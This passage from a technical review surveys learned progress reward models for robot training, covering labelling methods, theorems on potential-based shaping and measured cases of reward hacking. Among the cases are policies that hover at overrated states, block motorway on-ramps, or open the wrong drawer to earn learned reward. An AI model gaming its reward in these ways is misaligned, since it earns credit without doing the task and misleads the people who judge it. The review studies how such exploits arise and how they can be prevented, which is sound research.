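Suppose that placing a bottle takes progress from 0.50 to 0.80 and that in one recording this stage lasts 600 frames, or 20 seconds. The initial slope is 0.30/600 = 0.0005 per frame. At frame 240 the bottle slips out of the gripper, and the annotator marks the next 60 frames as an error. The target when the bottle slips is 0.50 + 240 × 0.0005 = 0.62. Since 0.62/60 is larger than 0.0005, β is 0.0005, and the target falls to 0.62 − 60 × 0.0005 = 0.59 by the end of the error. It then has to rise by 0.80 − 0.59 = 0.21 over the remaining 300 frames, so the new slope is 0.0007 per frame.

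| Frame | What happens | Target without the error label | Target with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stage begins with the bottle in the gripper | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 240 | The bottle slips | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 300 | The marked error ends | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 600 | The bottle is in the basket | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The target now correctly falls during an error, but the size of the fall depends on how long the error lasted, not on how much work it undid. Dropping the bottle lowers the target by only 0.03, although the robot has to pick it up again. At the new slope, the target is back at 0.62 after 43 frames, less than a second and a half, when the arm may still be reaching for the bottle. The target can also fall too far. If the first error in a stage lasts longer than the part of the stage before it, the target drops below the stage's starting value and removes credit for stages that are still complete.

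Every ReSTEP recording also ends in success. The rule always returns to the normal value at the end of the stage, so it doesn't cover attempts that never recover.

Wang, Niu and colleagues trained a new model, REMORA, on these targets. It keeps a running memory of the video and predicts a probability for each of 201 progress values. When several values look plausible, it selects the one closest to its previous estimate. They compared REMORA with SARM trained on the same targets.

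| Task | Test recordings (with errors) | Average error: REMORA | Average error: SARM | Rank correlation: REMORA | Rank correlation: SARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 196 (1) | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | 120 (25) | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.959 | 0.978 |

REMORA is clearly more accurate on parcels, but that test contains only one recording with a mistake. On bottles, where mistakes are common, its average error is only slightly lower, and SARM orders the moments better. Marked errors make up only about 3 per cent of the annotated bottle frames, so a model that missed them all could still score well on both measures. REMORA's more useful advantage may be that its estimates change more smoothly, since jitter in a progress score adds noise to any reward computed from changes in that score. All of these results measure prediction, because Wang, Niu and colleagues did not train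 a policy.

### Distance to success

Instead of correcting the clock, PRIME, the method of Wang, Tang and colleagues, replaces it with distance. Every moment of every demonstration becomes a point in a network. The method links consecutive moments, and it also links moments from different demonstrations if the robot's position is nearly the same and the camera images look alike. The length of a link is the distance the gripper moves, plus a smaller term for the movement of its fingers. Progress is then a matter of how far the robot still has to go:

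d(s) = length of the shortest path from s to a successful final state

rₜ = d(sₜ) − d(sₜ₊ₕ)

where h is the number of steps in a short sequence of actions. If an operator moves a peg a centimetre past the hole, waits and comes back, time labels rise throughout. In PRIME, the remaining distance grows by a centimetre, stays the same during the wait, and shrinks again.

This works only if another demonstration took the shorter route. If every operator makes the same detour, the network contains no alternative, so the detour counts as progress. Distance is also a poor measure of progress in steps that need force or patience but little movement, such as pushing a plug the last millimetre into a socket. Finally, the links must be physically possible. Wang, Tang and colleagues replayed links for 20 new demonstrations on the robot and found that more than 99.4 per cent worked. In the exceptions,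 an object had turned by less than 3 degrees in the gripper, which could still matter for insertion.

A data collector chose 120 pairs of images with small but important differences, such as whether a peg was directly above a hole or had drifted to one side. PRIME scored the better image higher in 92.5 per cent of pairs. Models trained on time labels did so in 70.0 per cent, and models trained on SARM's stage labels in 67.5 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

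The policy test used weighted imitation on a real robot arm. The table shows the percentage of 30 trials that succeeded after training on flawed demonstrations.

| Task | Plain imitation | Time labels | SARM's stage labels | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and place an object | 86.7 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| Insert a peg | 33.3 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Insert a peg, harder version | 20.0 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 70.0 |
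| Insert a charger | 10.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 50.0 |

With expert demonstrations, stage labels did worse than plain imitation on all three insertion tasks, while PRIME did better. This is probably because the decisive movements all fall within one stage, where SARM's labels still depend on elapsed time. PRIME also had the highest average success rate in simulated reinforcement learning, 67.4 per cent against 60.8 for time labels. That difference is about the size of the variation between training runs, so it is much weaker evidence than the results on the real arm.

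### Comparisons around a mistake

It is often easy to tell that a robot has lost progress but hard to tell how much. Two methods from 2026 therefore keep time labels for uneventful stretches of video and train the model on comparisons where something goes wrong.

*Event2Reward* gives time labels only to successful recordings in which annotators found no stall or setback. In the others, they mark the event and one or more reference moments. If the robot drops a cup and recovers it, the cup on the table should score lower than the cup in the gripper before the drop or after the recovery. With pₐ and pᵣ as the model's scores for those two moments, the loss for a frame t during the setback is

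ℓ = max(0, pₜ − min(pₐ, pᵣ) + m)²

where m is a required margin. If the model gives 0.50 before the drop, 0.55 after the recovery and 0.48 while the cup is on the table, and the margin is 0.10, the loss is (0.48 − 0.50 + 0.10)² = 0.0064. It reaches zero once the score for the cup on the table is 0.40 or less. Other versions of the loss cover stalls and setbacks from which the robot never recovers, so failed recordings are usable too.

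The labels specify the direction of a change but not its size, which depends on a margin that nobody measured. They also depend on annotators noticing the event. If annotators overlook a setback in a successful recording, it gets ordinary time labels, which count the setback as progress. To reduce this risk, people and a vision-language model labelled the data separately, and reviewers settled the disagreements. The two sets of labels agreed on the main type of event in 87.6 per cent of 8,146 recordings.

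An ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, separated the effects of time labels and comparisons within a recording. The researchers trained policies by reinforcement learning on four long tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and averaged the success rate over training. The average was 36.7 per cent with both kinds of label and 19.6 per cent with time labels alone. Combining time labels with judgements about which whole recording was better gave 19.4 per cent. A model trained further on comparisons alone was little use, because its scores for a typical recording varied by only 0.002, which made the reward almost zero.

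The combined model still often misjudged setbacks. On 46 recordings in which the robot lost progress and never regained it, the model's scores satisfied only 54 per cent of the comparisons, up from 42 per cent with time labels alone. The policies improved considerably despite these errors.

The main results all measure trained policies. During training, the reward model was frozen and its output was added to the ordinary success reward as potential-based shaping. Over 40 LIBERO tasks, average success was 18 percentage points higher than with the success reward alone. On three precise insertion tasks with a real robot, policies succeeded 60.0 per cent of the time after 30 minutes of training, compared with 37.8 per cent for Robometer's progress reward and 23.3 per cent for the success reward. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90.0, 81.7 and 66.7 per cent, in the same order. Adapting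 the model to each real task required ten recordings and about a minute of annotation.

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) requires even less labelling. In its method, retry-supervised value learning, the annotator marks only the moment when the operator begins to correct a mistake. The model then learns that progress should be lower around that moment than in the two seconds or so before and after it, with comparisons close to the moment counting for more. This label is a sensible choice because three annotators differed by only 0.19 seconds on average about when a correction started, compared with 0.51 seconds about when the trouble began and 0.66 seconds about when it ended.

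The method assumes that every correction works. Qin and colleagues left out corrections that did not help, long detours such as picking up the wrong object, and failures that could not be undone. Frames outside the short window around a retry also keep the label t/T. In the cup recording with the failed grasp, the six lost seconds would therefore still raise the labels outside that window.

Researchers often test progress models by checking whether scores rise in the right order over a clean, successful recording, but the prediction results show that this measure can be misleading. Robometer had the best rank correlation on this test, 0.994, but it scored the moments before a mistake above the mistake itself in only 8.6 per cent of cases. The figure was 29.6 per cent for a model trained on the number of steps left until success, and 74.0 per cent for the retry-supervised model, which had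 a rank correlation of 0.987.

Qin and colleagues also tried writing a drop directly into the target values, much as ReSTEP does. That version had a slightly better rank correlation but scored the mistake lower in only 48.6 per cent of cases. They suspect the model learnt the numerical pattern without learning what a mistake looks like. This is a reason to doubt targets like ReSTEP's, but not a decisive one, because Qin and colleagues' models learnt from 20 to 32 marked retries per task, while the ReSTEP bottle data has hundreds of errors.

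The policy test again used weighted imitation, on four real tasks with 20 trials each. Average success was 41 per cent with plain imitation, 63 per cent with weights from the steps-to-success model and 80 per cent with retry supervision. The method has not yet been tested with reinforcement learning.

### Resetting a stage after a failure

Grana asks the annotator for the most detail. Besides stage boundaries and outcomes, people mark intervals of clumsy execution and intervals of physical failure. If k of K stages are complete and the current one has local progress p, the target for the whole task is

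P = (k + p)/K

Within an attempt, normal execution advances p twenty times as fast as clumsy execution. A physical failure resets p to zero but does not change k. This avoids both of ReSTEP's problems with the size of a drop, as long as the failure undoes the whole stage and nothing before it. If dropping a screw also knocked the wing off the model aeroplane, the target would still include credit for the wing. Giving every stage an equal share is also a simplification.

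One step still relies on the clock. An annotator does not say how close a failed attempt came to success, so Cao and colleagues estimate it from the attempt's duration:

p just before the failure = 0.95 × min(1, duration/9 seconds)

The numbers are for inserting a screw and come from more than 20 trials, some with deliberate failures. In the worked example, the robot lost the screw after 8.33 seconds, so p rose to 0.95 × 8.33/9 = 0.88 and the whole-task target to 6.88/9 = 0.76. The target then fell to 6/9 = 0.67 and stayed there for 19 seconds, while the robot picked up a drill and held it over the empty hole. It reached 7/9 = 0.78 after a second attempt. Time labels would have counted those 19 seconds as progress. But the formula would also give 0.95 to a robot that fumbled with the screw for nine seconds, never got near the hole and then dropped it. The slower rate makes no difference if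 the whole attempt is clumsy, because the formula stretches the curve to reach the same final value.

To test the labels separately from the model, Cao and colleagues trained Robometer on its original kind of target and on theirs. Given a good and a bad moment from the same stage of different aeroplane-assembly recordings, the model ranked the good one higher 63.9 per cent of the time with the original targets and 83.8 per cent with the new ones. For a toy car, the figures were 76.0 and 87.0 per cent. They also checked whether scores fell at a failure and rose again afterwards. On the aeroplane, scores did so 59.7 per cent of the time with the original targets and 70.2 per cent with the new ones, but by their own formula, random scores would pass about 60 per cent of the time if the search window contains three scores.

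Grana had an average prediction error of 0.180 on 50 tasks that were not in its training data, compared with 0.227 for the best alternative. Both errors were measured against targets built by Grana's own rules. The policy results also favour Grana, but they come from few trials. In offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from stored rollouts, Grana's reward led to 13 successes in 20 trials at inserting a star-shaped piece and 8 in 12 at moving tubes to a rack. The best competing reward on each task led to 10 and 5 successes, respectively. On aeroplane and car assembly, weighted imitation succeeded in 7 of 12 trials on each task, against 5 of 12 for plain imitation.

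The largest improvement came without any further training of the policy. In a toy tractor assembly, whenever the robot seemed stuck, its policy model proposed four sequences of actions and predicted the outcome of each. The robot then carried out the sequence that Grana scored highest. It completed 9 of 10 assemblies this way, up from 2 of 10 without this help. But picking the best of four options is mild optimisation, so errors in the reward model have far less chance to matter than they would over thousands of policy updates.

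## Why can an accurate progress model still be exploited?

Most accuracy figures for progress models are averages over recordings that people or earlier policies produced. A model can have a high average accuracy and still make a poor reward, for two reasons. It may make errors that are rare in the recordings but easy for a policy to trigger during training. The formula that converts its scores into rewards may also reward the wrong behaviour, even when every score is correct.

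### Errors that hardly affect the average

Suppose a progress model is correct everywhere except in one state, which it overrates by 1.0. If that state makes up 0.1 per cent of the test frames, it adds 0.001 × 1.0 = 0.001 to the mean error. Nobody would notice this next to Grana's mean error of 0.180 on new tasks. But suppose a policy learns to reach that state after 10 of its 200 steps and stay there. It then spends 95 per cent of its time in the overrated state, and the model's mean error on the policy's own frames is 0.95.

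Learned simulators have the same weakness. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) points out that a simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to repeat. The paper proposes judging a simulator by the largest gap, over all policies, between a policy's return in the simulator and in the real world.

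Fluri and colleagues study the problem for reward models in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Their result is that low training error does not guarantee low regret, where regret is the true return a policy gives up compared with the best possible policy. A basic version takes only a few lines. Let the true reward R and the learned reward R̂ both lie between 0 and 1, let D be the distribution of state–action pairs in the data, and let J be a policy's average discounted reward per step. Then:

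mean error = E_D |R̂ − R|

regret(π) = max J_R − J_R(π)

If a policy π has regret L and the state–action pairs it visits make up a fraction of the data smaller than ε, then π is optimal for some learned reward R̂ with a mean error below ε. One such R̂ equals 1 on every pair that π visits and R everywhere else. Its error is at most 1 on the visited pairs and zero on the rest. Under R̂, π earns the maximum reward at every step.

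This worst case shows that a harmful reward model can fit the data well, not that training will produce one. It also depends on poor coverage. If the mean error is ε and every state–action pair has at least probability d in the data, no single error can exceed ε/d, and a policy that maximises R̂ has regret of at most 2ε/d. But with d = 0.001, this bound guarantees a regret below 0.1 only if the mean error is below 0.00005. For a robot that works from camera images, d is effectively zero, because almost every possible image is missing from the data.

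Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a reason for more optimism. They studied policy-gradient training, which makes actions with above-average rewards more likely. Each action's influence on training is proportional to its current probability, so errors on very unlikely actions should barely matter. They prove this for a simplified language model that produces one output and gets one reward. Training on the learned reward and training on the true reward give policies that differ by at most ε if

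π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T))

Here π₀(Z) is the combined starting probability of the wrongly rewarded outputs, Δ is the largest error, B measures the size of the model's input features and T is the training time. With Δ = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, π₀(Z) must be below about one in a million for T = 1, and below one in 24 billion for T = 2. Errors on more likely outputs may also be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover them. A robot also makes hundreds of choices in each attempt. If the score rises gradually on the way to an overrated state, training can lead a policy there one step at a time, even if the starting policy would almost never reach it by chance.

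Training on an imperfect reward may also make a policy worse late in training, after it has improved. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the true reward commonly rises at first and then falls as such training continues.

### Two definitions of a hackable reward

In symbols, Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

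J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

By this definition, even a perfect progress model can be hacked. Suppose the reward is the progress score at the end of an attempt, with 0 for a dropped cup, 0.4 for a cup in the gripper and 1.0 for a cup on the shelf. One policy places the cup on the shelf in 30 per cent of attempts and drops it in the rest, so its average reward is 0.30. Another picks up the cup and holds it until time runs out, which earns 0.40 every time. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the average reward but lowers the success rate from 30 per cent to zero, even though every score is correct.

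Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. Their result covers any set of policies that includes some policy and all its close neighbours, meaning those with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is true even if the set contains only policies that are nearly optimal for one of the rewards. It is not true for finite sets, which always have unhackable pairs of rewards that rank the policies differently. A progress score might therefore never reverse the true order of ten saved policies, yet be hackable once training can adjust a policy freely.

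Nearly every learned reward is hackable in this sense, so the label is little help in identifying which progress models are dangerous. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. The definition also counts cases where a policy does the task well but gets a low learned reward. These cases are mostly harmless because training is unlikely to find such a policy.

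Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy. A learned reward is an r-correlated proxy if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. It is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the cup example, if the base policy is the 30 per cent policy, each attempt ends with the cup either placed (score 1, success 1) or dropped (score 0, success 0), so the correlation is perfect. But a policy that only holds the cup earns more progress and never succeeds. If no policy can place the cup reliably enough to earn more progress than this, the progress reward is hackable.

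Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The χ² term measures how far the new policy's distribution of states and actions has moved from the base policy's. If the base policy spends 0.1 per cent of its time in an overrated state and the new policy spends 95 per cent, χ² is about 900 (0.95²/0.001 − 1). The proxy reward would then have to rise by more than 13 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any true improvement with a correlation of 0.9, and by more than 4 with a correlation of 0.99. If the new policy visits states that the base policy never reaches, such as the end of an attempt with the cup still in the gripper, the theorem doesn't apply.

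A correlation measured on recorded rollouts is useful only for policies that behave much like the recorded ones. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the correlation broke down in all five environments they tested, none of which involved progress models. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journeys under normal driving. But a policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely, and its true reward was about 25 times worse than the base policy's. The correlation should also be measured on the rewards the policy will receive, because a progress score can track success well even when the rewards computed from it do not.

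### Four ways to convert progress into reward

Scores that are safe in one use can be harmful in another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for picking the best of several finished outputs. In policy-gradient training, however, learning can be slower with a perfectly accurate model than with a much less accurate one if the accurate model gives most outputs nearly the same reward.

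For progress models, much depends on how scores become rewards. Suppose that a cup on the table scores 0, a held cup 0.4 and a placed cup 1.0. The model makes one mistake: when the gripper holds the cup at a certain angle in front of the shelf, it scores 0.9 instead of 0.4. An attempt ends when the score reaches 1.0 or after 20 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Four possible rewards for the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ are:

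- progress at every step: rₜ = p(sₜ₊₁)
- increases only: rₜ = max(0, p(sₜ₊₁) − p(sₜ))
- shaping form: rₜ = γp(sₜ₊₁) − p(sₜ)
- plain differences: rₜ = p(sₜ₊₁) − p(sₜ)

The table gives the discounted return for five behaviours. Each picks up the cup on the first step.

| Behaviour | Progress at every step | Increases only | Shaping form | Plain differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the cup on step 2 | 1.35 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
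| Hold the cup until time runs out | 5.13 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Hover at the misread angle from step 2 | 11.05 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Pick up and drop the cup ten times | 2.63 | 2.63 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Reach a pose on step 2 that the model wrongly scores 1.0 | 1.35 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

If the robot receives its progress score as a reward at every step, hovering earns eight times as much total reward as placing the cup, because success ends the attempt and stops the rewards. The model's mistake makes this worse but doesn't cause it, since holding the cup, which the model scores correctly, also earns more than finishing.

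If the attempt continues after success, placing the cup earns more than hovering, because every remaining step then earns 1.0, for a total of 12.23. But the advantage is small. If a failed placement leaves the cup out of reach, trying to place it is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time.

In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024) tested progress as a direct reward. A language model wrote short programs that computed progress from simulator variables such as the distance between a hand and an object. On 20 simulated two-handed tasks, policies rewarded with the summed progress values had an average success rate of 0.45. The researchers' own method, which used the same kind of program, had an average success rate of 0.59. It divided progress into narrow bands and added a bonus to the success reward, proportional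 to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a band. A policy that hovers in one band therefore receives a shrinking bonus, which after 100 visits is a tenth of its original size.

The gap was widest on a bottle-cap task (0.04 with direct progress, 0.94 with the bonus) and a kettle task (0.00 and 0.83), but direct progress did better on five of the 20 tasks. Direct progress also had only one training run per task, compared with five for the bonus method. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of scaling and weighting the terms of a dense reward, and do not report hovering. Their study is therefore good evidence that progress can work poorly as a direct reward, but not that policies were exploiting it.

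Rewarding only increases in progress stops the robot from accumulating reward by holding or hovering. But the robot keeps the 0.4 for a grasp and loses nothing when it drops the cup, so it can collect that reward repeatedly. Ten grasps yield 2.63, nearly three times as much as placing the cup.

The shaping form prevents this. In the sum of discounted rewards, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel:

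Σ γᵗ [γp(sₜ₊₁) − p(sₜ)] = γᵀp(s_T) − p(s₀)

Only the first and last scores remain in the total. Picking up and dropping the cup earns nothing overall, and hovering loses value with every step. But the formula cannot correct the final score, so a false 1.0 earns the same reward as a real one.

Plain differences omit the γ in front of the new score, so the terms no longer cancel completely. In the table, placing the cup still gives a higher return than hovering, 0.97 to 0.88, but hovering can give the higher return when finishing is slow or risky. Suppose the hovering arm has to move back to an ordinary carrying position, which scores 0.4, before it can place the cup. It loses 0.5 immediately and gains 0.6 after k more steps, so leaving is worthwhile only if 0.6 × γᵏ > 0.5. With γ = 0.95, k can be at most 3. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the arm has 1.8 seconds to place the cup. If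 it needs longer, staying at the overrated angle gives a higher return. With the shaping form, finishing before time runs out always gives a higher return than hovering, however long it takes.

### What the policy-invariance theorem guarantees

The shaping form comes from a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, their motivation was a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned a bonus for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. The theorem applies to a task that already has a reward R. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and train on

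R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policies for R′ are then exactly the optimal policies for R. The added rewards cancel as before, leaving a sum of −Φ(s₀) if an attempt never ends and Φ is bounded. This sum is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so it can't change which policy is best. A second part of the theorem, restated in *Robusta* (2021), is that for any added reward that cannot be written this way, there is some environment and some R in which no policy that is optimal for the combined reward is optimal for R.

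Attempts that end need one more condition, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over. The usual condition is that every final state has zero potential, including states where time runs out.

The theorem therefore guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policies for R. If learned progress is the only reward, R is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal for it. Shaping preserves that tie, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will place the cup. The differences between behaviours in the shaping column of the table come entirely from the leftover term γᵀp(s_T). If the final potentials were set to zero, as the theorem requires, all five entries would be zero. Bahrpeyma also distinguishes adding a term to the task reward from replacing the task reward with a learned one, for which the theorem gives no automatic guarantee.

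*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a learned score as the potential in the theorem. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images from simulated robot tasks, and a network trained on its answers produces the score. The simulator still gives a reward of 1 for real success. The potential is zero in final states and at most 0.9 elsewhere, so the step that completes the task earns at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

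In the cup example, combining a true success reward with this kind of shaping gives 0.95 for placing the cup on step 2 and zero for the other four behaviours, including the pose that the model mistakes for success. *Event2Reward* also added its progress scores to an ordinary success reward as shaping. Müller and Kudenko argue that errors in the potential can therefore slow learning but not make the final policy worse. This holds for the optimal policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn that policy in a fixed amount of training time. A badly wrong potential could keep the robot exploring near an overrated state until training ends.

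The reward model may also change during training, for example when people correct it with new annotations. According to Bahrpeyma, a 2012 extension by Devlin and Kudenko covers this if each reward uses the old state's potential from when the robot left it and the new state's potential from when the robot reached it. Müller and Kudenko instead recalculate all stored rewards whenever they update the potential. According to Bahrpeyma's analysis, each recalculated set of rewards satisfies the original theorem, but the policy learns from a series of different rewards, and the theorem doesn't cover how well that works.

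Other extensions have been less reliable. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward into potential-based form in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion could change the optimal policy.

### Robo-Dopamine and the "semantic trap"

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, apply the theorem to a progress model trained on about 3,400 hours of video. They argue that plain differences create a "semantic trap", in which a robot reaches a state with a high score and stays there instead of finishing the task. Under plain differences, each score Φ(sₜ) enters the return twice: with weight γᵗ⁻¹ when the robot arrives in the state, and with weight −γᵗ when it moves on. What remains is (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ), so for an attempt that never ends, the return is

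G = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ), summed from t = 1

Apart from a constant and a scale factor, this is the return from using progress as the reward at every step. Tan and colleagues conclude that the reward encourages the robot to stagnate.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion is too general. With accurate scores, the finished task is the highest-scoring state, so the best policy under this formula is to finish if the robot can do so safely and quickly. Stagnation earns more reward when finishing is risky or slow, or when the model scores an unfinished state too highly. The comparison with rewarding progress at every step also fails for attempts that end on success. With plain differences, the leftover term γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T) equals the reward for staying in the final state forever, so the robot loses nothing by finishing. In the cup example, hovering therefore earns slightly less than placing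 under plain differences, but eight times as much as placing when progress is rewarded at every step.

The trap may still be serious in practice. On three real tasks, average success was 85.0 per cent with the full method and 41.3 per cent without the policy-invariant shaping. Tan and colleagues report that the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stopped there. Many of their tasks involve precise insertion or assembly, where the last step is slow and easy to get wrong. The formula predicts stagnation under these conditions.

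Their solution is the reward

r = r_gold + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

where r_gold is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. To let real robots train without constant supervision, the researchers treat a task as complete when the estimated progress reaches 0.95. That estimate comes from the same model that supplies Φ. The theorem still applies, but the reward it protects is the model's own judgement that the task is finished. In the cup example, the hovering pose scores 0.9 and earns no completion reward. If the model overrated it by another 0.05, it would earn the same completion reward as a placed cup.

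The model correctly classified 167 of 180 recorded real rollouts as successful, partly successful or failed. It misclassified the other 13 before any policy had trained against it. Policies trained with the full method succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time on average over eight real tasks, compared with 68.0 per cent for a method with a sparse reward, so false completions evidently did not dominate training on those tasks. But training took only about 150 rollouts, which gave the policies little time to find the model's errors.

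### Scores that depend on history

The theorem also assumes that Φ depends only on the current state, but many progress models use the history of the attempt as well. Robo-Dopamine's standard score averages three estimates. One compares the current images with the start of the task, and another with the goal. The third adds a predicted change to the previous score, so it depends on the route the robot took.

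This can make a loop raise the score. In the third estimate, a forward movement closes some fraction of the remaining distance to 1, and a backward movement removes some fraction of the progress so far. Suppose the score is 0.50, the arm moves forward, and the model correctly predicts a fraction of 0.20. The score becomes 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.60. When the arm moves back to where it was, the correct fraction is 0.167, which would return the score to 0.50. If the model predicts 0.10 instead, the score falls only to 0.54. After many repetitions, it levels off at about 0.64, with the arm back in its original position. Averaging with the other two estimates reduces the problem considerably. If both are accurate, the score stays at about 0.51 after any number of loops.

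The cancellation doesn't require the potential Φ to depend only on the current state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues from this that a potential based on the full history still preserves the optimal policy. For the total return, the argument holds if there is a separate true reward and the final potential is zero, because the inflated scores then cancel too.

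A potential that depends on history makes learning harder, though, because most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of a state from what the robot currently observes. In the original theorem, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). If Φ depends on history, two visits to what looks like the same state can have different potentials, and the same movement can earn different rewards because of information that isn't in the value network's input. Bahrpeyma concludes that the guarantee then has to be stated for whole histories, unless a summary of the history contains everything the potential depends on. For Robo-Dopamine's standard score, the running score is such a summary, so giving it to the policy and the value network along with the current observation would restore the theorem's assumption that the potential depends only on the state.

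## Have optimisers exploited learned progress rewards in practice?

Policies have exploited learned rewards in Atari games and simulated robot tasks, and some of the resulting behaviour has carried over to real robots. Showing this requires measuring both the learned reward and the true outcome during training, without training the policy on the true outcome. Many robotics papers report only the true outcome. Most experiments that report both used rewards learned from something other than people's judgements of progress.

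### Frozen reward models in Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Atari games suit such a test because the game score is a known true reward, which the researchers could hide from the agent and use only for evaluation.

Their agent learned nine games from expert demonstrations and a reward model. The reward model learned from comparisons between clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long. It predicts a reward for every step, adds these up to give totals R̂₁ and R̂₂ for the two clips, and converts the totals into a probability:

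P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the annotator prefers clip 1. Training adjusts the rewards until its predictions match the recorded choices. In most runs the annotator was a program that compared the clips' true scores and supplied up to 6,800 comparisons per game.

Ibarz and colleagues normally updated the reward model with new comparisons throughout training. In a further experiment, they froze the reward model from the best run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score plummeted.

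Human labelling error can't explain this, because the frozen models came from the best of several runs and each game had only one run with human labels, so the labels must have been computed from the score. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that timing is the cause. The learned rewards matched the score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and an agent could exploit rewards that arrived at slightly the wrong moment. A progress model could have the same weakness if it tracks whole recordings well but misjudges single actions.

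Reward hacking persisted only when the feedback stopped. With continuing feedback, the score sometimes dipped while the predicted reward rose, but annotators could mark down the new behaviour once it became common. Cabi and colleagues later corrected their robot's "delusions" in the same way.

In the runs with real human labels, people were clearly worse annotators than the program in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because they tried to encourage behaviour that they thought would help. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. More labels of this kind would not have removed the exploit, because the agent was doing what the labels rewarded. Progress annotators face a similar risk, since they also must judge how much an intermediate step is worth.

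### Varying the optimisation pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton developed this comparison further with language models in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). They varied how strongly they optimised a learned reward and tracked a separate "gold" reward, which stood in for what people want. Beyond a certain point, further optimisation lowered the gold reward.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable experiment with robots. In the main task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further and fails to open the middle one. The simulator records which drawer moved, but the reward models receive only camera images and the instruction.

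The researchers took a policy that had learned by imitation and trained it further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Every run used 5,040 attempts and a frozen reward model. Before this training, the policy opened the right drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1 per cent. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals of roughly 3 to 5 points either side.

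| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's estimate that the task succeeded | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's progress estimate, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B, a model that scores attempts from 1 to 5 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three learned rewards made the policy better at the task but much more likely to open the wrong drawer. The same training with the true reward improved success without increasing wrong-drawer openings, so the learned rewards were responsible for the increase. Luo and colleagues then did three more runs each with Robometer's success estimate and the true reward. Over all eight runs per reward, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 8.3 percentage points higher with Robometer's estimate than with the true reward (p = 0.0002).

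Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. The success rate rose, so it isn't hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the policy to end up worse than it began. But the policy learned a behaviour that earns reward without doing the task, and a team that monitored only the success rate would have missed this.

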